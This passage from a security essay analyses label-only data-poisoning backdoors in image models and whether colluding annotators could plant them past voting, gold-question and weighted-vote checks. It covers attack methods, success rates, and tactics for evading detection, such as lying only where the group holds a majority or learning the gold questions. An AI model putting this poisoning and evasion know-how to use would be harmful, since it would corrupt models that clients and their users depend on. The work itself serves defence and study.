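At this stage the labels can be mixtures, such as 70% truck and 30% deer, because small adjustments to a mixture are easy to calculate. If the attacker could reduce $L$ to zero at every step, a client's model trained on the clean images with these labels would follow the expert's path and acquire its backdoor. In practice the match is imperfect, so the paths drift apart, but Jha and colleagues expected them to drift slowly enough for the backdoor to survive.

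An annotator has to submit one class per photograph, so the third stage turns the mixtures into ordinary labels. Each photograph gets the score

$$s_i = \max_{c \neq y_i} \ell_{i,c} - \ell_{i,y_i},$$

where $y_i$ is the correct class of photograph $i$ and $\ell_{i,c}$ is the strength that the second stage assigned to class $c$. A high score means that the matching process strongly favoured some wrong class. The attacker changes the labels with the highest scores, gives each photograph the wrong class it scored highest on and leaves all the others correct. He can change more labels for a stronger backdoor or fewer for a less noticeable one.

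The changed labels don't all have to turn trucks into deer, because the score covers the whole dataset. Of the 1,500 changes Dey and Islam examined, 1,297 were made to images of trucks, roughly a quarter of all the trucks, and a couple of hundred to other classes. The new label was "deer" in 1,209 of the 1,500 changes.

FLIP does more than find trucks that happen to look like the trigger. When Jha and colleagues relabelled the 1,000 images whose pixels matched the trigger most closely, the attack success rate was 17.9%, compared with 16.2% for randomly chosen images and 99.4% for FLIP. The labels seem to work in combination. Early in training, the wrong labels push the model in much the same direction as correct ones would. After about 200 batches, they start to push it more in the direction that triggered images would. But nobody has given a simple account of what the chosen photographs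 have in common.

### How well FLIP works

For the main experiment, Jha and colleagues trained ResNet-32, a small image-recognition network, on the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. They averaged each result over ten training runs. The table gives the attack success rate for different numbers of changed labels and includes two runs on other networks.

| Network and trigger | 300 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels | 1,500 labels |
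|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, faint ripple over the whole image | 54.9% | 87.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-32, small patches in all four corners | 95.3% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-32, three coloured pixels | 6.0% | 10.8% | 21.2% | 29.9% |
| ResNet-18, faint ripple | 32.2% | 49.0% | 81.2% | 82.4% |
| VGG-19, faint ripple | 9.2% | 21.4% | 48.0% | 69.5% |

With the ripple and 1,000 changed labels, the model's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. With 1,000 trucks relabelled at random, it fell almost as far, to 91.0%. The two training sets contain the same number of wrong labels and produce about equally accurate models, but the trigger works 99.4% of the time on the first model and 16.2% of the time on the second. I think this comparison is the best argument for the security view, because a quality check that only counts errors would rate both sets the same.

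Three hundred labels is 0.6% of the dataset. A client who accepts 99% label accuracy therefore tolerates enough errors for the corner-patch backdoor, provided the attacker can choose which labels are wrong.

But FLIP's success depends on the trigger, the network and the dataset. With the three-pixel trigger, which changes the image least, the attack never succeeded as much as a third of the time. Backdooring VGG-19, a larger network of an older design, took far more wrong labels than backdooring ResNet-32. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, raising the number of changed labels from 500 to 1,500 increased the success rate only from 56.0% to 57.0%. On CIFAR-100, the success rate was 82.2% with 1,000 changed labels and 95.2% with 1,500.

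The attacker does not need to know exactly which model the client will train. Jha and colleagues designed labels against ResNet-32 and then trained ResNet-18 on them, and 1,500 changed labels still gave a success rate of 98.0%. The same labels gave 63.0% on VGG-19. The rate was about 40% on a large vision transformer pre-trained on other images, with only its last layer retrained on the poisoned labels. Clients now commonly start from a large pre-trained model, so the 40% figure may be a better guide to their risk than the 99.4%.

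FLIP can also make a single trigger work on photographs from every other class. That is harder than attacking trucks alone, but 1,500 changed labels still gave a success rate of 95.6%.

Dey and Islam repeated the central experiment in 2026 and got 99.7% with 1,500 changed labels. On three other pairs of classes they got between 94.4% and 99.4%. With a patch trigger they reached only 32.4%, but they put the patch in one corner, whereas Jha and colleagues had put it in all four. The lower figure is therefore not a failed replication, though it suggests the result depends heavily on the trigger.

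Xu and colleagues got much weaker results when they tested FLIP on six image datasets. Raising its success rate above 50% often lowered accuracy by more than 8 points, and it failed on handwritten digits, traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet. They were presenting a rival attack, used a different network and aimed the trigger at every class. But Jha and colleagues also aimed it at every class in one CIFAR-10 test and got 88.9% success with a 1.6-point loss of accuracy, so those differences may not fully explain the gap. Xu and colleagues blame FLIP's dependence on a close match between the attacker's practice model and the client's. I'd treat FLIP as well replicated on small photographs under favourable conditions, and much less certain elsewhere.

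A client that takes its labels from someone else's model runs a further risk, because such a model can return mixtures of classes. The attacker can then skip FLIP's third stage and blend a little of the second stage's output into otherwise correct labels. Jha and colleagues got 99.0% attack success and 91.0% accuracy with labels that gave 80% of the weight to the correct class and 20% to the second stage's mixture. Labels from a conventionally backdoored model had transferred almost none of the backdoor.

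### A feature that the photographs already share

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, the source of the cloudy-day example, describes a simpler attack than FLIP. The attacker relabels the training photographs that happen to share some feature, and the model learns that feature as a shortcut, which lets it predict the label without recognising the object.

The feature must occur in about as many photographs as the attacker can relabel, because every photograph that has it but keeps its correct label trains the model to ignore the feature. It must also be simple, or the model may learn some other shortcut first. If the attacker wants to use the backdoor on images of his choice, he must be able to add the feature to a new photograph with a tiny edit.

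The experiments use a feature that, unlike cloudy weather, no person would notice. The attacker takes a small square of pixels in the bottom-right corner (3 by 3 for CIFAR-10), multiplies each pixel by a random weight and adds up the results. He then relabels the 5% of photographs with the highest totals. He doesn't need to know anything about the client's model.

The attack gave these success rates on images that had the feature naturally and on images that the attacker had edited to add it:

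| Images and model | Natural feature | Edited image |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST handwritten digits, simple two-layer network | 61.1% | 76.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 89.9% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformer | 62.7% | 39.1% |

All of these rates started at about 10%. The attack raised them well above that, but they are still far below FLIP's best, and it needs 2,500 wrong labels on CIFAR-10. With only 2% of the labels changed, most edited images failed to activate the backdoor, although images with the natural feature often still did. Heavier data augmentation, meaning that the client trains on distorted copies of its photographs, could also break the shortcut, according to the paper. FLIP was already tested with random cropping and mirroring.

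In exchange, the wrong labels are spread more evenly across classes. FLIP mislabels about a quarter of the trucks in the truck-to-deer attack. With the corner-pixel feature, the mislabelled photographs come from all the other classes, with only slightly more from one, so a client looking for a single badly labelled class would find little.

A natural trigger also appears in ordinary photographs, however, so the backdoor can cause errors with no attacker present. Suppose that 5% of the test images have the corner feature, as in the training set, and the model misclassifies nine in ten of them when they belong to other classes. Accuracy would fall by about four points. Xu and colleagues see this as the main weakness of earlier label-only attacks. A rarer trigger does less damage but may leave too few examples for the model to learn from.

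### What the newer attacks add

In their own attack, Xu and colleagues try to avoid that trade-off by using software to search for the best natural trigger. They train a generator, a network that produces two versions of each image, one with some feature and one without. A second network penalises versions that don't look like real photographs from the collection. A third has to tell the two versions apart, which pushes the generator towards a feature that is easy to recognise. All three networks also receive the image's correct class, so that the feature will tend to be one that varies among trucks, for example, rather than one that distinguishes trucks from deer.

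The attacker then runs the third network over the client's photographs and relabels those that show the feature most strongly. On CIFAR-10, relabelling 45 photographs, or 0.1% of those outside the target class, gave 98.5% success. On CIFAR-100, the same proportion gave 45.9% and ten times as many gave 96.7%, so much of the success comes from the wrong labels, not just the edits to the test images. The average loss of accuracy was about 0.2 points at the lowest relabelling rate. The attack worked on four different networks, with more than 90% success on every collection tested.

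If those numbers hold up, a low error rate should reassure a client much less, because no labelling operation can promise fewer than 45 mistakes in 45,000. But the backdoor is harder to trigger, since the attacker has no fixed pattern to stick on an object or lay over a photograph. He must run each image through his generator before it reaches the client's model, and in the experiments he also told the generator the image's true class. The attack therefore suits someone who uploads files to a website much better than someone standing in front of a camera.

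In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) attacked object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it. Their trigger was plainly visible: a person holding an umbrella overhead. They found 1,779 suitable images among the 118,287 in a standard collection (1.5%) and changed the labels on the people under the umbrellas. In one version, the attacker relabels the person as a "stop sign". In another, he deletes the person's box, so the trained detector misses people under umbrellas.

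They tested the result on nine phone videos, totalling 17,100 frames, shot in different lighting and from different distances and angles. With a steady person and umbrella in view, both versions succeeded more than 98% of the time. When the umbrella kept moving and other people or umbrellas appeared, the rate stayed above 95%. Frames from the same video look very alike, so this is weaker evidence than 17,100 separate photographs would be, but the test is still much closer to real use than one on altered image files.

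With human annotators, I'd worry most about the umbrella attack. They need no access to the client's model, and no software to pick out the images because they can recognise the trigger by eye. A missing box also looks like an ordinary oversight, and anyone can activate the backdoor by opening an umbrella.

The attack depends on what the client has collected, because the attacker can't add photographs. Zhao and colleagues found that it works only if he relabels more than 0.9% of the images, or about 1,065 in this collection. If too few images show the scene, he has to choose another trigger. The backdoor will also affect innocent people with umbrellas. In a test set of 5,000 images with the same proportion of such scenes, about 75 would show the fault. That might barely change the overall score, but someone who looked at the failures could spot the pattern.

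### The freedom to choose

These experiments differ in what the attacker must know. FLIP requires access to the training photographs and is less effective when the attacker sees only some of them. Xu and colleagues' attack also requires the photographs, but they report 90.3% success on CIFAR-10 when the attacker sees only a tenth of them. The corner-pixel attack requires a calculation on every image. The umbrella attack requires only the objects' names and positions, which annotators supply as part of their job.

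In all of them, however, the attacker looks through the available images and chooses which labels to change. Much of their success comes from this choice. Jha and colleagues found that FLIP became much weaker when they chose its label changes at random instead of taking those with the highest scores. When Xu and colleagues replaced their learned feature with a simple rule, relabelling the darkest 1% of the photographs, success on CIFAR-10 dropped from 100% to 42.9%. It was 11.4% when they relabelled half as many.

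All of them also assume that the wrong labels are already in the training set. A vendor that labels the whole collection could put them there, but if several annotators label each item, one annotator's wrong labels would first have to prevail over the others' answers.

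## How many of the right labels a colluding group can win

To get a wrong label into the training set, an annotator must first receive the photograph he wants to mislabel. If the client has several people label each photograph, he and his partners must also outvote everyone else who labelled it.

### Random assignment and a majority vote

Suppose a client buys $k$ labels for each photograph, where $k$ is odd, assigns the work at random and accepts the majority answer. A colluding group supplies a share $q$ of all the labels. If honest annotators are always right, the group gets its way only where it holds more than half the votes:

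$$P(\text{group wins}) = \sum_{i=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{i}\, q^{i}(1-q)^{k-i}.$$

The formula is the same as for honest mistakes, with the group's share of the work, $q$, in place of the error rate. With three labels per photograph, the group holds exactly two votes with probability $3q^2(1-q)$ and all three with probability $q^3$. For a group with 5% of the work, these add up to 0.0071 + 0.0001, or about 0.7%.

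Now suppose the group wants to change 1,500 particular labels in a set of 50,000 photographs, as in the largest version of FLIP.

| Group's share of the work | Labels per photograph | Photographs it wins | Out of the 1,500 it wants | Out of all 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 5% | 75 | 2,500 |
| 5% | 3 | 0.7% | 11 | 360 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.1% | 2 | 60 |
| 20% | 1 | 20% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 20% | 3 | 10.4% | 156 | 5,200 |
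| 20% | 5 | 5.8% | 87 | 2,900 |

Honest mistakes would raise the 156 to about 169 if honest annotators are 90% accurate and their errors fall evenly on the nine wrong classes. But an account can normally answer each photograph only once, so a group with just two accounts would win about 9% of photographs instead of 10.4%.

Jha and colleagues tested 150 changed labels, close to the 156 in the table, and found that the ripple trigger worked 12.4% of the time and the four corner patches 28.4%. With 100 changed labels, the ripple worked 5.5% of the time. Eleven wrong labels would almost certainly have no effect. Without redundancy, though, a group with a fifth of the work would get 300 labels. With that many changed, the ripple worked 54.9% of the time and the patches 95.3%.

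These comparisons probably overstate what the group could achieve. Jha and colleagues used the 150 labels that FLIP scored highest, while a group that wins a random tenth of a larger plan would get a mix of good and mediocre changes. They did not test such a random subset. The nearest evidence comes from Dey and Islam, who deleted suspicious images from poisoned training sets and retrained the model. In the truck-to-deer attack, about 130 of the 1,500 wrong labels survived, and the trigger worked 0.2% of the time, hardly more than in an unpoisoned model. In the dog-to-cat attack, about 485 survived, and the success rate fell from 94.7% to 24.3%. The deletions removed the most out-of-place images first, so the survivors were not a random sample, and these results only hint that the remains of a large plan work less well than a plan designed to be small.

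The number of wrong labels is a poor guide to whether an attack will succeed. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports backdoor experiments on a language model in which the number of poisoned examples stayed the same and only the choice of examples varied. The success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Those examples contained the trigger, unlike the photographs in a label-only attack, but the result makes it hard to predict what effect any particular set of 156 labels would have.

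### Planning around the photographs it controls

A sensible group would find out which photographs it holds a majority on and choose the most damaging changes among those, rather than plan 1,500 changes across the whole dataset and hope to receive the right photographs. With three labels per photograph, a group that does a fifth of the labelling controls 5,200 photographs, including about 520 trucks, and one that does a twentieth controls 360, including about 36 trucks.

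Jha and colleagues estimate that an attacker could train one practice model and work out the labels in just under an hour on a single graphics processor. They normally used 50 practice models, but 1,000 changed labels still gave a success rate of 98.0% when they used only one.

They also tested an attacker who sees only a random share of the CIFAR-10 photographs. He planned his changes from that share, and they trained the client's model on the full set. The table shows how often the ripple trigger worked, with random relabelling of trucks for comparison.

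| Photographs the attacker knows | 300 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels | 1,500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54.9% | 87.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| 80% | 42.5% | 80.0% | 96.6% | 98.5% |
| 60% | 45.8% | 68.4% | 85.5% | 92.4% |
| 40% | 28.7% | 45.2% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| 20% | 7.2% | 10.9% | 15.7% | 21.8% |
| Random trucks, no planning | not tested | 7.7% | 16.2% | 23.0% |

An attacker who knows 60% of the photographs is still dangerous, while one who knows 20% does about as well as someone who relabels trucks at random. This may be partly because a fifth of CIFAR-10 contains only about 1,000 trucks, so the attacker runs out of the photographs he most wants to relabel. But even 500 changes, which would use at most half of those trucks, gave only 10.9%.

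If photographs are assigned at random and each gets three labels, a group needs to do about 29% of all the work to control 20% of the photographs, and about 43% to control 40%. A group with a fifth of the work would control only about half as many photographs as the attacker in the 20% row, who already did badly. So for FLIP, this experiment mostly supports the quality-control view. If the client buys only one label per photograph, a group with 40% of the work would match the attacker in the 40% row, which is bad for the client, but that is a very large group.

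The test may understate what a group could do, because a group sees more photographs than it controls the labels for. If it does a fifth of the work and each photograph gets three labels, it sees 48.8% of the photographs and controls the labels for 10.4%. It could practise on all the photographs it sees, and it might also find similar ones elsewhere. Jha and colleagues varied the group's knowledge and control together, so nobody knows how much the extra knowledge would help.

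Annotators usually have to label one photograph before getting the next, so they can't compare photographs before choosing which labels to change, as FLIP does. Partners also need to know that they have the same photograph before either of them gives it a false label. Otherwise they will be outvoted on many photographs, leaving a record of disagreement without changing the final labels.

Xu and colleagues tested their natural-feature attack with access to only some of the photographs, specifically to cover individual annotators. With access to a tenth of them, the attack succeeded 90.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 20.4% for FLIP. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 68.2% and 1.3%. A tenth of CIFAR-10's training set is 5,000 photographs, about the number that a group with a fifth of the work controls when the client buys three labels for each photograph.

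That result is surprising because the other nine tenths of the collection should also contain photographs with the feature, and those keep their correct labels. It deserves independent replication. If it holds up, redundancy with random assignment would not stop a group of that size. The same may not be true of a group with a twentieth of the work, which would have to choose from about 360 photographs. Those may include very few strong examples of any feature.

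Random assignment is a stronger defence against attacks whose trigger people can recognise. For the umbrella attack, a group would have to win about 1,065 of the 1,779 suitable photographs that Zhao and colleagues found, or 60%. With three labels per photograph, the group would have to do about 57% of all the labelling, so it would need to make up most of the workforce.

### A few people often do most of the work

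With three labels per photograph, the fraction a small group wins grows roughly with the square of its share of the work. A group that does 5% of the work wins 0.7%, and one that does 10% wins 2.8%. Very few people may be needed to do 20% of a single job, even on a platform with hundreds of thousands of workers.

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) reports the shares of three language datasets that the five most productive annotators wrote. Annotators wrote multiple-choice questions for CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, and for MultiNLI they wrote sentences that agree or conflict with a given sentence.

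| Dataset | Annotators | Examples | Top annotator | Top two | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 11,096 | 17.1% | 31.6% | 69.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 5,457 | 24.0% | 31.8% | 52.8% |
| MultiNLI | 380 | 402,517 | 9.6% | 14.1% | 22.0% |

Suppose a client bought three labels per item and the work was divided as in CommonsenseQA. The most prolific annotator would label 51% of the items and the second most prolific 44%. If assignment were otherwise random, both would label about 22% of the items, and on those they could outvote the third annotator. If the work were divided as in MultiNLI, the top two would both label only about 4% of the items.

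Small groups of annotators also produced most of the data in other datasets. *INFOTABS* (2020), which presents a dataset of sentences about tables, reports that the top 40 annotators produced about 90% of the data. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) found the same pattern in four of the eight datasets it examined.

These figures may not carry over to labelling photographs, because writing tasks may suit a few committed people better than labelling does. But the work was also unevenly divided in *Hotter and Colder* (2025), in which volunteers rated the sentiment and emotion of Icelandic blog comments. The 170 annotators gave an average of 113.7 labels each, but the median was 27.5, so the less active half supplied at most about 12% of the labels.

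Clients often create this concentration on purpose. According to Geva and colleagues, clients commonly pick a small group of good workers to produce examples in bulk. This makes annotators easier to assess, but it gives each trusted annotator a larger share of the votes. A client can spread the work much more widely. In one image dataset that Geva and colleagues mention, 33,000 workers supplied 1.7 million examples, about 50 each. An attacker would need about 6,600 accounts with average output to supply a fifth of those examples.

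The top annotators in these datasets were presumably honest. An attacker would have to become one of them, or recruit one, and do a lot of acceptable work in the process.

### Several accounts and a choice of tasks

A person with one account can't win a vote of three, however much work he does, because he has only one vote on each photograph. With a second account, he has two of the three votes on any photograph assigned to both. Suppose he does 10% of all the work and splits it evenly between two accounts. Since each photograph gets three labels, each account labels 15% of the photographs. If the client assigns photographs at random, about 2.3% of them go to both accounts. If he can steer both accounts to the same photographs, the overlap is the full 15%.

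A colluding group gains more from choosing which photographs it labels than from having more accounts. If the client buys three labels for each of 50,000 photographs, the group needs two votes to win a photograph. Winning 1,500 chosen photographs therefore takes 3,000 of the 150,000 labels, or 2%. Under random assignment, the same share would win about 2 of the 1,500. Buying five labels per photograph hardly helps against a group that can choose, because it would then need 4,500 of 250,000 labels, or 1.8%.

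Redundancy therefore protects the client mainly when annotators can't choose what they label. Workers on Mechanical Turk could choose their jobs, but choosing a job is easier than finding 1,500 particular photographs within it. The group must also reach those photographs before honest workers have supplied all the labels each one needs. *Hotter and Colder* gives weak evidence of how choice affects a job. Participation fell for tasks later in the sequence, so some tasks got fewer labels than others. The paper recommends randomising the order, which would also make it harder for the group to reach the photographs it wants, provided annotators couldn't keep skipping until they got them.

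### One label, or the same few annotators throughout

Some datasets have too few votes per example for redundancy to help. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) surveyed hate-speech datasets and found that most used several annotators per example, but 13 relied on a single annotator at some stage. When clients gave each example to only some of their annotators, they usually chose two and never more than five.

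Two labels can't settle a disagreement, so the client can buy a third whenever the first two differ and accept the majority. A colluding group then wins exactly the same photographs as if the client had bought three labels for every photograph, and the client saves the price of the third label whenever the first two agree. Buying only one label per photograph saves more, but a group that does a fifth of the work then wins a fifth of the photographs.

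In 47 of the surveyed datasets, every annotator labelled every example, so the formula for random assignment doesn't apply. If three people label the whole dataset, two who collude control every label, but one acting alone controls none. No such dataset had more than seven annotators per example, so four conspirators would have had a majority in any of them. A client who picks the panel by hand may find it easier to keep conspirators out than an open platform would, but one bad recruitment decision can give them control of every label. In the extreme case, a client buys finished labels from one firm that supplies every vote.

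### Winning with fewer votes

A client who weights votes by reliability may give a conspirator more than one vote's worth of influence. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, designed an attack on Dawid and Skene's method for yes-or-no questions. Conspirators who oppose honest workers on every item get low reliability estimates and lose their influence. So the attack makes them agree with honest workers where they are unlikely to change the result, and saves their disagreement for items they can overturn. It chooses their answers to make this sum as large as possible:

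$$\text{number of items overturned} + \lambda \sum_j (\alpha_j + \beta_j),$$

where $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are the estimated rates at which conspirator $j$ is right when the true answer is "yes" and when it is "no". The number $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about looking reliable. Miao and colleagues assume that he knows every honest answer, which they present as a worst case.

Under the voting weights from the quality-control literature, an annotator with an estimated accuracy of 99% can outvote two honest colleagues with 90% accuracy on a yes-or-no question, because his vote has a weight of 4.6 and theirs total 4.4. A group of such annotators would need only one of the three votes on an item, and a group that does a fifth of the work has at least one vote on 48.8% of the items. But each member must keep his estimated error rate below about 1.2%, or two honest annotators will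 outvote him.

This is much harder with ten classes, because two honest annotators rarely make the same mistake. If both are 90% accurate, with their errors spread evenly across the wrong classes, and both say "truck", a lone conspirator who says "deer" wins only if the client's software estimates that he mislabels fewer than one truck in 6,600 as a deer. CIFAR-10's training set has only 5,000 trucks. Classes that honest people often confuse, such as dogs and cats, would give him a better chance.

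### An experiment that would settle it

*Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) comes closer to what a backdoor needs, because the attacker chooses which items to corrupt while his workers blend in with normal ones. But like Miao and colleagues' attack, this one aims at errors in the combined answers, and a backdoor depends on what a model learns from those errors. FLIP and its successors test what the model learns but leave out the voting. No published experiment seems to run a label-only attack through both assignment and voting.

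Such an experiment could start with CIFAR-10 and a simulated workforce that divides the work realistically and includes honest annotators who confuse similar classes. The colluding group would see only the photographs its accounts receive, and would have to label them in order. The client would combine the labels by majority vote or by Dawid and Skene's method, train a model on the result and measure the attack success rate. Repeating this with randomly assigned tasks and with tasks the annotators choose would show how small a share of the work the group needs to plant a backdoor in each case.

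It would also take little computing time. Jha and colleagues needed about 40 minutes to train each client model, so ten runs of 20 different settings would take roughly 133 hours on one graphics processor, plus the time to plan the attacks. The most useful setting to test first is Xu and colleagues' attack with a fifth of the work and three labels per photograph, because the existing results come closest to beating the vote there.

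## Whether the checks notice a worker who errs rarely and on purpose

Colluding annotators who can outvote the others must also avoid having their accounts closed before the job ends. FLIP changes 3% of the labels, so an annotator who followed its plan on every item he received would deliberately mislabel about three in a hundred. Honest annotators also make mistakes, so the client has to detect an error rate about three percentage points above theirs.

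### How many gold questions it takes

Suppose honest annotators get 5% of items wrong, and a saboteur deliberately mislabels another 3%, for a total of 8%. The client tests each annotator on 50 gold questions and requires 80% correct, which allows ten misses. An honest annotator misses 2.5 on average and the saboteur misses 4. The saboteur would fail this test about once in 600 attempts.

A stricter pass mark catches more saboteurs, but most still pass, and the client loses more honest annotators. If the client dismisses everyone who misses six or more, it catches 21% of saboteurs and loses about 4% of its honest annotators. If it dismisses everyone who misses five or more, it catches 37% of saboteurs and loses 10% of its honest annotators.

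The client can do better with more questions. The number it needs is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2,$$

where $p_0$ is the honest error rate and $p_1$ is the saboteur's. The constant 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% of honest annotators, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of catching a saboteur. With error rates of 5% and 8%, the answer is about 380 gold questions per annotator. Limiting false alarms to 1% raises it to about 600.

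When saboteurs are rare, most of the people flagged will be honest, even with a false alarm rate of 5%. If ten of 1,000 annotators were saboteurs, the client would flag about eight of them and 50 honest people. It could give all 58 a second round of questions, which is much cheaper than testing everyone twice.

Under the square-root rule of thumb, an annotator would see 380 gold questions only after giving about 144,000 labels, which is nearly the whole of a job with 50,000 photographs and three labels each. If the client made every fifth question a gold one, the annotator would reach 380 after 1,900 answers, which a prolific annotator could easily give.

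Checks in practice can be far lighter. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), 2,571 Mechanical Turk workers each sorted 200 CIFAR-10 photographs. An obvious image appeared every 20 questions as an attention check, so each person saw about ten. The researchers removed the 14 people who scored below 75% on these. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) lists this rule among the controls that reduced human error in the dataset. The rule suited a study of honest uncertainty, but a saboteur who wanted to mislabel six of his 200 photographs could have passed by answering the obvious ones correctly.

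An attacker needs many labels to win votes, and an annotator who gives many labels also answers many gold questions. This is a good objection to the arithmetic so far. Suppose a group gives a fifth of the labels in the three-label job, or 30,000, and the client adds one gold question to every four ordinary ones. If the group uses ten accounts, each answers 750 gold questions, and the client would catch nearly all of the accounts. If it uses a hundred, each answers only 75, and the client would catch about a quarter of them while dismissing 3% of honest annotators. The group would lose some of its votes but could keep working.

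Honest annotators also differ from one another, which is a harder problem for the client. The formula assumes that they all have a 5% error rate, when some are surely nearer 2% and others nearer 8%. Suppose their error rates follow a bell curve around 5% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and saboteurs' rates follow the same curve moved up by 3 points. Unlimited gold questions would measure each annotator's error rate very accurately, but they wouldn't show why the annotator got questions wrong. A cut-off that spares 95% of honest annotators would still catch only about 26% of saboteurs.

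This also assumes that the gold questions include the kind of item the saboteur attacks. If that kind is half as common among the gold questions as in the ordinary work, his error rate on them falls from 8% to 6.5%, and the client needs about 1,400 questions instead of 380. If it is missing, his error rate on the gold questions is the same 5% as everyone else's, and adding more questions without that kind of item won't expose him.

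### Counting errors class by class

So far the client has used a single score for each annotator, which hides the most useful evidence, namely how the errors are spread across classes. If the saboteur makes all his deliberate errors on trucks, and trucks are a tenth of his work, he mislabels 30% of the trucks on purpose. His error rate is then 35% on trucks, compared with 8% overall.

A client can catch a saboteur like this one with far fewer questions if it counts errors separately for each class. Suppose it asks 14 gold questions per class, 140 in all, and flags anyone who misses four or more in any one class. It would flag about 4% of honest annotators and 78% of such saboteurs. With a single score, the client would need about 380 questions to do about as well. Counting by class also means the client doesn't have to guess which class he will attack.

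FLIP's label changes are concentrated enough that an annotator's confusion matrix would show them plainly. By Dey and Islam's totals, the truck-to-deer attack changed 1,500 labels, of which 1,297 were on trucks and 1,209 became "deer". At least 1,006 trucks, or 20% of all the trucks, must therefore have been relabelled "deer", a mistake that an honest person would very rarely make. In the dog-to-cat attack, 1,416 of the changes were on dogs and 1,499 of the new labels were "cat", so at least 28% of all the dogs were relabelled "cat".

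The pattern is fainter if the attacker changes only 300 labels, which was enough to make the corner-patch trigger work in experiments by Jha and colleagues. Dey and Islam give no class counts for this smaller attack. If the proportions stayed the same, about 4% of trucks would be relabelled as deer, or 5.7% of dogs as cats.

The signal is also weaker if honest annotators already confuse the two classes. The table estimates their mistakes using the error rates of the model that Dey and Islam trained on correct labels. It shows how many gold questions from the attacked class a client would need in order to catch 80% of annotators who follow the plan while flagging at most 5% of honest ones.

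| Attack | Honest annotator makes this mistake | Saboteur makes this mistake | Gold questions needed from that class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks to deer, 1,500 changes | 0.1% | 20% | 8 |
| Trucks to deer, 300 changes | 0.1% | 4% | 39 |
| Dogs to cats, 1,500 changes | 6.1% | 34% | 12 |
| Dogs to cats, 300 changes | 6.1% | 12% | about 140 |

These question counts are too low for a client that doesn't already know which mistake to look for. It would have to ask as many questions about each of the ten classes, or about 1,400 in total for the last row. Ten classes can also be confused with one another in 90 ways. To check for all of them without constant false alarms, the client would need stronger evidence for each, which takes even more questions.

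Dey and Islam also warn that FLIP's method doesn't force the changes into one class. An attacker who knew that the client counted errors by class would have reason to look for changes spread across more classes.

A client can still detect label changes spread across many classes if the changed photographs all receive the same new label. The corner-pixel attack relabels about 2,500 CIFAR-10 photographs, less than 6% of each of nine classes. But the target class has only 5,000 genuine members, so about a third of the photographs that end up with its label don't belong there. The client would see this if it checked what share of the photographs each annotator labels "deer" really show deer, as well as what share of the trucks he labels correctly.

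Xu and colleagues' attack is too small to show up in either count. Its 45 changes affect 0.1% of the photographs outside the target class and make up under 1% of those that end up with the target label. An annotator who did a tenth of the labelling would make four or five of them. If the attack works as well as reported, a client can't rely on any annotator's error record to reveal it.

### Comparing annotators with one another

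When several people label each item, the client can also use ordinary items to check the annotators, by comparing each one's answers with the majority's. An annotator who labels 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs sees about 500 dogs. At the honest rate in the table, he would label about 31 of them as cats, give or take 5. Under the 300-change plan, he would label about 59 as cats. With hundreds of answers to compare, the client can easily detect even the hardest case in the table.

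Clients rarely set cut-offs to catch such small differences. In the Brexit labelling project by Rizoiu and colleagues, annotators matched the majority on 74% of labels in production. A typical annotator who added 3% of deliberate errors would have scored about 71%, well above the 50% needed to stay on the job. The cut-offs were meant to catch people who hadn't read the posts. Those people had still met the project's approval-rate requirement, which Rizoiu and colleagues attributed to clients' reluctance to reject work.

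Comparison with the majority also assumes that the majority is right. A lone saboteur is usually outvoted, and each disagreement counts against him. A colluding group can avoid this by mislabelling only photographs on which it holds two of the three votes. Its members then agree with the majority every time they lie, and the check marks the honest third annotator wrong.

Those bad marks would be hard to notice. Suppose a group does a fifth of the work and changes 300 trucks to deer in this way. The group would outvote one honest annotator on about 277 of the images and hold all three votes on the rest. Honest annotators give 120,000 labels in this job, so the 277 bad marks would add 0.2 percentage points to their average error rate. The conspirators would agree with the majority slightly more often than the honest annotators.

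The client could still find a trace, but only by checking who disagreed with whom across many images. Many different honest annotators would appear to have mislabelled deer as "truck", and the same few accounts would have disagreed with them each time. An ordinary agreement score wouldn't reveal this pattern because it is calculated for one annotator at a time.

Gold questions don't have this weakness. The group's members give about 3,000 truck labels, and around 620 of them (21%) are lies. Eight gold trucks per account would expose most of the members, if the client looks at truck errors separately and the gold trucks look like ordinary work.

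*Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) showed that colluding workers can learn which questions are gold. They could then answer those questions honestly and lie only on the others. The workers in the experiment didn't attempt this sabotage. They spent more time on the gold questions without neglecting the rest, and the overall quality of their work rose.

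### Attacks on weighted voting

Two groups of researchers have tested whether malicious annotators can disguise themselves as reliable and still do damage under weighted voting.

Miao and colleagues tested their attack on Dawid and Skene's method with three real datasets of yes-or-no answers. They added simulated malicious annotators, who made up 3% to 27% of the workforce, and gave each one a random selection of about as many items as the average honest annotator had labelled. They then counted how many final answers changed, averaging over 50 runs.

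The damage varied widely between datasets. In one, 64 people judged whether the smiles in 2,134 photographs were genuine, with about eight labels per photograph. When 27% of annotators were malicious, nearly half the final answers changed. In another, 85 people judged the sentiment of 1,000 tweets, with 20 labels per tweet, and the same share of malicious annotators changed no more than 2% of the final answers.

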